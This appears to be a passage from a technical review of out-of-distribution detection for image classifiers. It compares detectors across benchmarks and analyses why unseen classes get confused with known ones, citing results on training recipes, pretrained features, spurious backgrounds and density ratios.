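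| Nearest neighbours | Distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | Distance and outputs | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| CIDER | Metric learning | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.690 | 0.922 |
| Outlier exposure | Outliers | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | not tested | not tested |

ASH is the best detector in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance easily beats the softmax score on CIFAR-10, but does worse than it on near-OOD images for both ImageNet benchmarks. A designer who relied on CIFAR-10 results could therefore pick a detector that does worse than the softmax baseline on larger images.

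ASH's lead on ImageNet-1K also comes mostly from far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. It beats the softmax score by 0.105 on these images but by only about 0.02 on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has progressed more slowly partly because researchers designed and tested methods mainly on far-OOD datasets.

Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD AUROC in the table on every benchmark that supplies outliers. But on CIFAR-100, its far-OOD AUROC is 0.814, below the 0.829 of relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers.

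CIDER's original evaluation included no near-OOD set for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues filled this gap and found a near-OOD AUROC of 0.731, well below the softmax score's 0.803. On far-OOD images, CIDER scored higher, at 0.805 against 0.778. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER also did better on far-OOD images than nearest-neighbour distance applied to an ordinary network, but worse on near-OOD ones. Spreading the known classes apart, as CIDER does, seems to help mainly with inputs that resemble none of them.

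Other changes to training were also more useful on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, reached an AUROC of 0.923 on near-OOD images and 0.967 on far-OOD images, higher than every post-hoc detector. But on ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD AUROC was 0.746, below the softmax baseline. Zhang and colleagues think such methods may need larger networks or longer training to work at that scale.

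Most training methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but a few lowered it much more. UDG, which tries to separate known from unseen classes in unlabelled images, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%. Speed varied even more than accuracy. On batches of 200 ImageNet images, the softmax score and ReAct took little longer than the classifier alone, while ASH, nearest neighbours and CIDER could take orders of magnitude longer.

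The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 figures are averages over three training runs, and for most detectors the standard deviation is below 0.01. The ImageNet-1K figures come from a single network, so a gap of 0.01 between two detectors there may disappear if the network is retrained, especially with a different training procedure.

### Adding altered images of known classes

Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods on the full-spectrum version of the ImageNet-1K benchmark, where the detector should also accept corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes. The table shows three detectors, including GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares an image's features with the typical features of its predicted class.

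| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

The detectors do much worse on the altered images than these averages suggest. The benchmark adds about 50,000 altered images to 45,000 ordinary ones, and the AUROC on the combined set is the average of the AUROCs on the two parts, weighted by size. Adding the altered images lowers the softmax score's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.608, so its AUROC on those images alone must be about 0.47. This means that an altered image of a known class tends to score slightly lower than an image of an unseen class.

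Accuracy fell as well, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the classifier labelled only about 35% of the altered images correctly. Some of these rejections are therefore useful, because they catch images that would have received the wrong label. But a detector that rejects drawings of dogs more readily than photographs of unseen animals is responding to style at least as much as to class.

MOS, which arranges the known classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop in near-OOD AUROC, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best result, 0.697, came from combining SHE with a network trained using AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of the same image.

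Wang and colleagues treat altered images in the opposite way, as inputs that a detector should flag. This affects which scores look best. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit and the energy score averaged 0.925 and 0.926 over ten test sets, compared with 0.916 for the softmax score and 0.886 for ODIN. Wang and colleagues recommend the first two, and report that they also do well on larger images. Their AUROCs for a ResNet-50 show where that advantage comes from:

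| Score | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | Unseen classes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.6463 | 0.8053 | 0.8068 |
| Maximum logit | 0.6792 | 0.8671 | 0.8074 |
| Energy score | 0.6805 | 0.8704 | 0.8065 |

The three scores are nearly tied in the last column, which averages four tests on ImageNet and bird species where the unseen classes appear in the same kind of photographs as the known ones. The two scores that use magnitude beat the third only by flagging altered pictures of known classes, which the full-spectrum benchmark counts as a mistake. OpenOOD v1.5 fits this pattern, since the energy score beats the softmax score on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images but not on its near-OOD ones.

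Wang and colleagues also propose a measure that counts accepting an input as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and rejecting it as correct if the label would have been wrong. The softmax score averaged 0.661 over thresholds, the maximum logit 0.658 and the energy score 0.655. The differences are small, but the order is the reverse of the AUROC ranking on the altered images.

### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

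*Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) found a significant correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its open-set recognition performance. This supports the idea that designers could improve rejection simply by training the best classifier they can. Krumpl and colleagues cite a later study of many pretrained networks that found the same correlation when the softmax score served as the detector.

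In other studies, higher accuracy did not always come with better rejection. Zhang and colleagues found that transformers were not clearly better at rejection than a ResNet-50. They had expected an improvement because the transformers are more accurate on ImageNet-1K (81.1% for a ViT-B/16 and 81.6% for a Swin-T, against 76.2% for the ResNet-50). ASH and ReAct, the best post-hoc detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and detection rose together on small datasets but moved in opposite directions on large ones.

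Such comparisons often change the architecture, the dataset or the loss along with the accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in their training methods. They used eight OOD datasets: the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, a collection of synthetic images, and MNIST and FashionMNIST, whose images look very different from photographs.

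AUROC first rose with accuracy and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50, and −0.08 above it. Over the whole range it was 0.04. The pattern appeared in all four groups of OOD sets, and with FPR95 the pattern was reversed.

The rising part comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits. The most extreme example was 54.6% accurate and had an average AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 75.9% and 0.889 for a network trained the same way on unaltered images. The correlation of 0.38 may therefore reflect the effects of adversarial training rather than a general benefit of accuracy.

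The falling part is weak. A correlation of −0.08 is statistically significant here only because the data contain thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set, and combinations that share a network are not independent. It would be wrong to conclude that accuracy itself harms detection. Three networks with nearly the same accuracy show how little it determines:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average AUROC over all detectors |
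|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| SupCon | 77.4% | 0.790 |

Calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, was also a poor guide to AUROC. The rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and almost all of it came from adversarially trained networks.

### How MixUp narrows the gap

MixUp trains a network on weighted averages of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. If a training image is 70% cat and 30% dog, its target is (0.7, 0.3). The loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a larger gap increases the loss. For an ordinary image of a cat, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Training on mixed images therefore discourages the large logits that known images would otherwise get.

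CutMix does something similar by pasting a patch of one picture onto another. The TorchVision 2 recipe, from a widely used software library, combines both methods with label smoothing, which replaces a target of (1, 0) with one such as (0.95, 0.05). With that target, the best gap is only about 2.9, even for an unblended picture.

Krumpl and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of unseen plants and animals from iNaturalist. The last two columns give FPR95.

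| Training | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct accepted about half as many unseen images as the maximum logit did on a network with ordinary training, but more than the maximum logit did on one trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe. The newer recipes weaken the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on. In the TorchVision 2 network, for example, the share of activations near zero was over a hundred times higher than in the network with ordinary training.

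SCALE and ReAct performed clearly worse on the networks above baseline accuracy, but GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers with those of the training images, hardly declined. Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance were also fairly stable, because they depend less on the absolute size of activations. The split between stable and unstable detectors was the same on four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet.

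Wang and colleagues' experiments with MixUp on CIFAR-10 suggest that how much it harms the detection of unseen classes depends on the kind of unseen image. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%. When the unseen images came from six other datasets, the average AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.878 for the softmax score and from 0.945 to 0.835 for the energy score, reversing their ranking. When the unseen classes came from the same collections as the known ones, the averages changed by at most 0.004. MixUp seems mainly to remove the extra signal available when images look unlike the training data.

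AugMix avoids the problem because it blends copies of one picture, so the label stays the same. In OpenOOD v1.5, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest of any combination Zhang and colleagues tried. RegMixup, a variant of MixUp, lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 0.824 to 0.794.

### Choosing a detector for a particular network

Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The choice of detector alone accounted for 7% and the choice of network alone for 10%, but the match between the two accounted for another 21%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector struggles, the match accounted for about a third. A test on one network therefore measures a detector's fit with that network as much as its overall quality.

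SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, although it was among the detectors whose performance fell most from the original ResNet-50. It did very well on networks similar to the ResNet-50 but only moderately well on many others. GRAM came second at 6.54, and its AUROC averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower than on the original network. The leading detectors on established benchmarks are a reasonable choice for a classifier trained with a standard procedure. If the classifier is heavily regularised, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or evaluating detectors separately on that network.

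GRAM's high rank is surprising because it did poorly in OpenOOD v1.5. Its AUROCs for ImageNet-1K were 0.617 on near-OOD images and 0.797 on far-OOD images, well below those of the softmax score. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method and uses intermediate layers. Their OOD sets also included digits, clothing and synthetic images, for which early layers may be especially useful. Either difference could change the ranking, so a poor result in one benchmark is weak evidence against a method until someone has checked the code.

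### Do detectors only find the classifier's mistakes?

A detector might do well simply by recognising images that are easy for the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by splitting the known images into those each network labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. They measured how well a detector distinguished each group from OOD images and from the other group. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 56 networks and four types of OOD image.

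| Detector | Correct against wrong | Correct against OOD | Wrong against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The softmax score largely measures whether the label is right. A known image that the classifier mislabels scores not much higher than an image from an unseen class, so the detector often rejects it. GRAM's score contains no information about whether the label is right, and it separates correctly labelled and mislabelled known images from OOD images equally well. Nearest-neighbour distance falls between the two but is much closer to GRAM.

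This difference helps explain why earlier studies linked accuracy to detection. For a network with accuracy a, the overall AUROC is

a · AUROC(correct against OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong against OOD).

With the softmax figures above, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% raises the overall AUROC by 0.1 × (0.907 − 0.677), or 0.023, even if the network is no better at recognising unseen classes. With GRAM, the same gain in accuracy leaves the overall AUROC unchanged. In studies that use the softmax score, more accurate classifiers will therefore tend to appear to be better detectors, unless the new training method also lowers the two separate AUROCs, as MixUp can.

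Some detectors that use the softmax score or the logits do more than find the classifier's mistakes. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated mislabelled known images from OOD images significantly better than chance. Detectors that worked well on correctly labelled images also tended to work well on mislabelled ones, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The choice of detector depends on what should happen to known images that the classifier gets wrong. The softmax score tends to reject them, which is useful if a person should review them but unhelpful if rejected images are supposed to reveal new classes, because many will be difficult examples of known ones.

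### Features from large pretrained models

All the networks compared so far learned from the known classes alone. CLIP and DINOv2 instead learn general features from very large image collections, and a designer can apply those features to a chosen set of classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat detectors built on such models as a separate category and divide them by how many labelled examples of the known classes they use: none, a few or the full training set.

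Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers with the same ViT-Base architecture. The first was trained on ImageNet labels in the usual way. The second was CLIP, used without further training, which assigned each image to the class whose name matched it best. The third added a single linear layer, trained on ImageNet labels, to DINOv2's fixed features. They tested two detectors that work with all three classifiers, the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit.

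DINOv2 was more accurate than the ordinary classifier and clearly better on both near- and far-OOD images, whether or not the test included altered images of known classes. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. This may be partly because many detectors don't work with a classifier built from class names. Zhang and colleagues noted that the one detector designed for CLIP at the time amounted to the softmax score.

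More recent detectors haven't removed CLIP's weakness on near-OOD images. With Bolluyt and Comaniciu's ReMaD, CLIP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was only 0.658, whereas the softmax score of an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 0.760 on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. Detecting near-OOD images requires features that separate the known classes, and CLIP's features can represent a picture well without separating ImageNet-1K's thousand classes.

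How the large model is adapted also matters. Wang and colleagues plotted various networks' performance at open-set recognition against their performance at OOD detection and found that the two rose together. CLIP followed this trend when they trained a linear layer on its fixed features, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model or used it without further training.

Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, doesn't seem to explain DINOv2's advantage by itself. One of Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50s was trained with DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, on ImageNet images alone. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly below the 0.889 of the ordinarily trained network mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues report a small gain for a DINO transformer, whose maximum logit scored 0.812 on easy unseen ImageNet classes and 0.760 on hard ones, against 0.803 and 0.751 for a ResNet-50. But their table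 lists the same ResNet-50 figures under another network's name, so this comparison may be unreliable.

The size and variety of DINOv2's training data are a more likely explanation, and they make its results harder to interpret. DINOv2 and CLIP were probably both trained on many pictures of the categories in SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets. For these models, "unseen" can only mean absent from the designer's list of classes. That is often what a user needs, since a system for sorting cats from dogs should reject a fox even if the underlying model was trained on pictures of foxes. But a high AUROC on foxes doesn't show how the system would handle an object that was also missing from the pretraining data.

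## Why known and unseen classes are confused

A detector built on a classifier usually measures either how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain the classifier is about its label. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. An image of an unseen class can have ordinary features, and the classifier can label it confidently. Images of known classes can also have unusual features or uncertain labels. They conclude that such detectors are misspecified for the task, and that changing the score, model size or training procedure cannot fully fix this.

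### Unseen classes with the features of known ones

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the known classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A network trained to classify cats, airplanes and trucks can identify cats by their fur and legs, which dogs, an unseen class, also have. Training did not require it to learn the shape of a muzzle or an ear. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, any score computed from those features, including one based on the logits, will be the same for both, so telling them apart requires a network with different features.

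Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an idealised version of this for networks trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. They split each image x into class features, which determine the label y, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. They assume that training finds the representation z that minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the trade-off. Recording in z that every training image is an X-ray would increase the first term without improving the prediction of y, so the best representation contains no information about the domain.

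Real networks compress less than this. Yang, Kar and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53% for networks trained on medical images and tested on handwritten digits. Random scoring would give 95%, so the features still held some information about the domain. But 53% is very poor for images that look so different.

Li and colleagues estimated how often the features of known and unseen images fail to differ in larger networks. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both known and unseen images. A real detector would not have those labels. They tested the oracle on held-out images, using features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The unseen images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 known ones. On the harder sets, even the oracle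 could not fully separate known from unseen images. They call the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

That term is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a feature is near −3 for cats, near 3 for trucks and near 0 for an unseen class. A linear score can only rank the images by the value of this feature, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class mean would separate the unseen class almost perfectly. Such arrangements matter less when there are hundreds of features, but a more flexible oracle might still find differences that a linear one misses.

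### Useful directions hidden among irrelevant ones

Even when the features differ, a detector may lack information about which differences matter. Suppose known images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on every feature, and an unseen class's mean differs by 3 on one feature. The squared distance from the known mean along that feature alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.97.

Adding 100 independent features on which the two groups do not differ raises the average squared distance from 1 to 101 for known images and from 10 to 110 for unseen ones. The gap is still 9, but the distances within each group now have a standard deviation of about 15, so the AUROC falls to about 0.67.

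Li and colleagues measured this effect by giving the Mahalanobis detector some help. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the known and unseen features together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This splits the detector's error into three parts:

- Indistinguishable features: 1 − AUROC of the oracle.
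- Irrelevant features: AUROC with the selected directions − AUROC with all of them.
- Other causes: AUROC of the oracle − AUROC with the selected directions.

For example, if the detector scores 0.75 with all directions and 0.86 with the selected ones, and the oracle scores 0.92, the three parts are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.06. They add up to the detector's total error of 0.25.

Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it removed nearly all of the avoidable error, as measured with the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, but they use only images from known classes. With the transformers, they performed little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD.

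A designer cannot choose directions this way, because the choice depends on the unseen images. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. The invented example shows why, because a detector that keeps only the one useful feature will do no better than chance on another unseen class that differs only on one of the other 100 features.

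*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which is mainly about a faulty benchmark, reports the same kind of gap between an oracle and detectors without OOD data on different tests.

### Uncertainty about the label

Output-based detectors also struggle because images from known classes can be hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with the unseen-class images in ImageNet-OOD. The classifiers were much less certain about the multi-label images than about other known-class images, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from unseen-class images was only around 0.6.

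Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and tested it on dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks. Scores computed from ImageNet classifiers' outputs were about as good as chance at detecting the "striped" images in the Textures dataset as unseen. This may be partly because the known classes include striped animals such as zebras.

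"Striped" is only one category of Textures, and Li and colleagues present it as an example of failure, so it does not show how common such failures are. In their broader test of 14 models on three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy score and entropy also averaged above 60%.

They report a similar result for the language model BART, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR95 was at least 95% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting its examples may be correct. QNLI, which is based on questions and Wikipedia passages, is a better test of unseen classes. The FPR95 on QNLI is 83–88% in the detailed results but above 92% in the main text.

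Combining features with outputs does not reliably solve the problem. Two scores can correct each other only when they make different mistakes. When Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores, the sum beat both for some models on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Larger models and ensembles

Larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, so fewer unseen classes should look like known ones. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on 12 models, the largest being ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 transformer. Its error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points, so the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The best of six ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and selecting directions with OOD data recovered much of the difference.

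Scale still helped a great deal. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit fell from 80.4% for a ResNet-50 to 44.8% for the large DINOv2 model, and that of the softmax score fell from 77.4% to 56.2%.

Pretraining data also mattered. In a comparison of 54 models, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD than other networks with similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so their pretraining had probably included the supposedly unseen classes. The result is therefore a poor test of detecting new classes, but it shows that a network can learn the missing distinctions when its training includes them.

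Ensembles take a different approach. They train several networks on the same data and average the predictions. The uncertainty of the average, measured by its entropy, has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members.

The second part, epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. If one network gives cat and dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.368. If both networks give (0.9, 0.1), the disagreement is zero. Similarly, in the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, every network in an ensemble might confidently label a dog as a cat, leaving little disagreement.

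More training data can make disagreement between possible models less useful for detecting unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a distribution over possible weights, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training images grew, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single ordinary classifier. They argue that with unlimited data from the known classes, epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the weights) would vanish, even though unseen classes would still exist.

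This argument is weaker for weights that the known images do not constrain. If a feature is zero in every training image, its weight has no effect on the predictions for those images. Different networks can then make different predictions for an unseen image that activates the feature, however much ID data they are trained on. An ensemble may therefore detect some unseen classes, but it will not detect a dog whose features match a cat's in every network.

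### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A network can also accept an unseen image because it contains something that often appears with a known class, such as a background. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate pictures of land or water. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then gave it two kinds of unseen images: land and water scenes without the known birds, and images from three unrelated datasets. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score for each.

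| Training birds shown on their usual background | Land and water scenes | Unrelated images, average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. A stronger link between bird and background also made unrelated images harder to reject. Results on the scenes varied by 12 to 13 percentage points between runs, so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

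At 50%, the background gives no information about the kind of bird, yet the detector still accepted most of the scenes. Reliance on a misleading cue therefore cannot fully explain this. Every known image also contained a land or water background, so these scenes resemble part of every training image.

In a second experiment, the network learned to distinguish grey hair from other hair colours. In the training data, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men. The unseen images showed bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The network labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. The energy score had an FPR95 of 71.3% on these images, compared with an average of 13.9% on unrelated images.

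Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors. The following results are for Waterbirds with 70% of the birds on their usual background.

| Detector | Land and water scenes | Unrelated images, average |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% |
| Energy score | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| GRAM | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The two detectors that use features rejected almost all the unrelated images but still accepted most of the scenes. GRAM did much better on a dataset of coloured digits, with an FPR95 of 4.3% on unseen digits that shared the training colours. But it accepted 81.2% of the images of bald men, more than the energy score did.

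Training on several environments does not necessarily remove the cue. Ming and colleagues model each image as a mixture of class features and environmental features, all with Gaussian distributions. They show that some combination of environmental features can predict the label equally well in every training environment, so even a classifier required to work the same way in all of them may use it. For an unseen image with no class features, the probability of the first class is then

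p = σ(2βt + log(η/(1 − η))),

where σ is the sigmoid function, t is the strength of the environmental cue, β is how informative the cue is, and η is the share of training images in the first class. With η = 0.5 and β = 1, a cue of t = 2.3 gives a probability of 0.99.

The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. Unlike the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data, this failure can occur with ordinary inputs. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the problem to images with several spurious cues, such as a background and another object that often appears with the known class.

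### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. An unseen object tends to activate fewer of the features that support any known class, so its largest logit is low. In one of their networks, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class had about ten features with activations above 1, compared with about six for an image of an unseen class.

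Dietterich and Guyer tested a network trained to recognize eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, on pictures that also showed unseen kinds, such as cats, cars and sofas. To check whether features responded to the object and not the background, they blurred the object in each picture and measured which activations changed. They then compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its average contribution for known images of the predicted class.

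For the unseen image with the lowest top logit, the features that normally indicate the object's presence lowered the logit by 6.23. Features that become active when the object is absent, and count against the class, lowered it by another 1.11. All other features affected by the blurring lowered it by only 0.18. Across 857 unseen images, the first group of features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

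The unseen images that the detector scored as most familiar activated these supporting features more strongly than the average known image did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident mistakes on new categories that closely resemble known ones.

The hypothesis also predicts mistakes on known classes. If something hides part of a dog, the dog's familiar features disappear and the detector may reject it. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for known against unseen objects fell from 0.671 to 0.540. The detector should make the opposite mistake and accept an unfamiliar object if a dog is in the same picture, because the dog alone can produce a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one.

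They also predicted that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more specific features. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unseen, and trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they used the largest logit among the ten known classes as the detection score. Training on the additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Unlike outlier exposure, this training gives each additional class its own label, so the network has to learn what distinguishes those classes from one another.

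They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, since the logit uses the features relevant to each class. It did so on all five of their test sets, for example by 0.757 to 0.540 on CIFAR-100. This is weaker support for the hypothesis, because Müller and Hein showed that irregular feature lengths can also harm Mahalanobis distance, and the distance works much better on some transformers.

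If the hypothesis is right, it also limits how much ensembles can help. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from averaging over uncertainty when the networks all represent images with similar familiar features. They think an ensemble would need to explore different representations to help substantially.

They suggest that reliance on familiarity may be inherent in learning features without seeing the unseen classes. But some detectors use other information. ViM penalises the part of a feature vector that known images rarely use, so it can respond to something new even when familiar features are present. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small weights in the final layer suppress features that could reveal an unseen class. Its detector combines the features before and after this suppression, and the paper reports that both contribute to performance.

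*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly treats parts of an input that the learned features cannot explain as evidence of novelty, and reports fewer missed anomalies. Familiarity therefore seems to explain logit-based scores well, but other signals are available.

### Why the density of known images is not enough

One might avoid the classifier altogether and train a generative model to estimate the density of known images, p_in(x). An image with a low density would then count as unseen. Li and colleagues object that this leaves out how likely the image is under the unseen classes. If a share π of all inputs is unseen, Bayes' rule gives

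P(unseen | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)),

where p_out is the density of unseen inputs. This probability falls as p_in/p_out rises, so the best possible score is

S(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x).

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with known inputs drawn from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unseen inputs drawn from N(2, 1). The best score is then

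S(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x,

so a detector should reject large values of x. The density of known inputs alone gives a different order:

| x | Density of known inputs | Density of unseen inputs | Ratio, known to unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.14 |

An input at −3 is rare among known inputs but far rarer among unseen ones, so a detector should accept it. A threshold on the density of known inputs would reject it before an input at 2, which is probably unseen. Ranking inputs by the ratio of known to unseen density gives an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.855 for the known density alone.

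A less accurate model of the known inputs can be a better detector. Suppose the score is the density of N(μ, 1). The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855, but μ = −1 gives 0.919. As μ moves towards −∞, the score's ranking of inputs approaches the ratio's, even though the model describes the known data less and less accurately.

But this works only because the unseen inputs are on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, a detector that rejects large values would have an AUROC of 0.08, while the correct density would still have 0.855. The density is therefore a reasonable hedge when nothing is known about the unseen inputs. It would give the best ranking if they were spread evenly over the whole space, but whether they are spread evenly depends on how one measures them. For example, replacing x by x³ changes which inputs have a low density but doesn't change the ratio.

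Several detectors described earlier can be read as rough estimates of this ratio. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares a class density with a background density, which stands in for p_out. A classifier with an extra class for outliers learns p_out from its training outliers. Both estimates fail when the background density or the training outliers differ too much from the unseen inputs the classifier receives.

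Li and colleagues found the same conflict between modelling and detection in real features. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model to features from a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The model fitted known images less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Ignoring the covariance can also fail. In Bolluyt and Comaniciu's tests on CLIP, plain Euclidean distance did no better than chance on far-OOD images.

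Models of whole images had similar trouble. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows, which compute an exact density for each image, on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. Detection improved at first as the models fitted the faces better, but then got worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where it could often reconstruct noisy images accurately despite never having trained on them.

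Density can also reflect distinctions that do not matter to the user. Suppose half of the known images show dogs from 1,000 equally common breeds and the other half show cats from ten. A model that captures each breed's frequency will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are known.

### When detection is learnable

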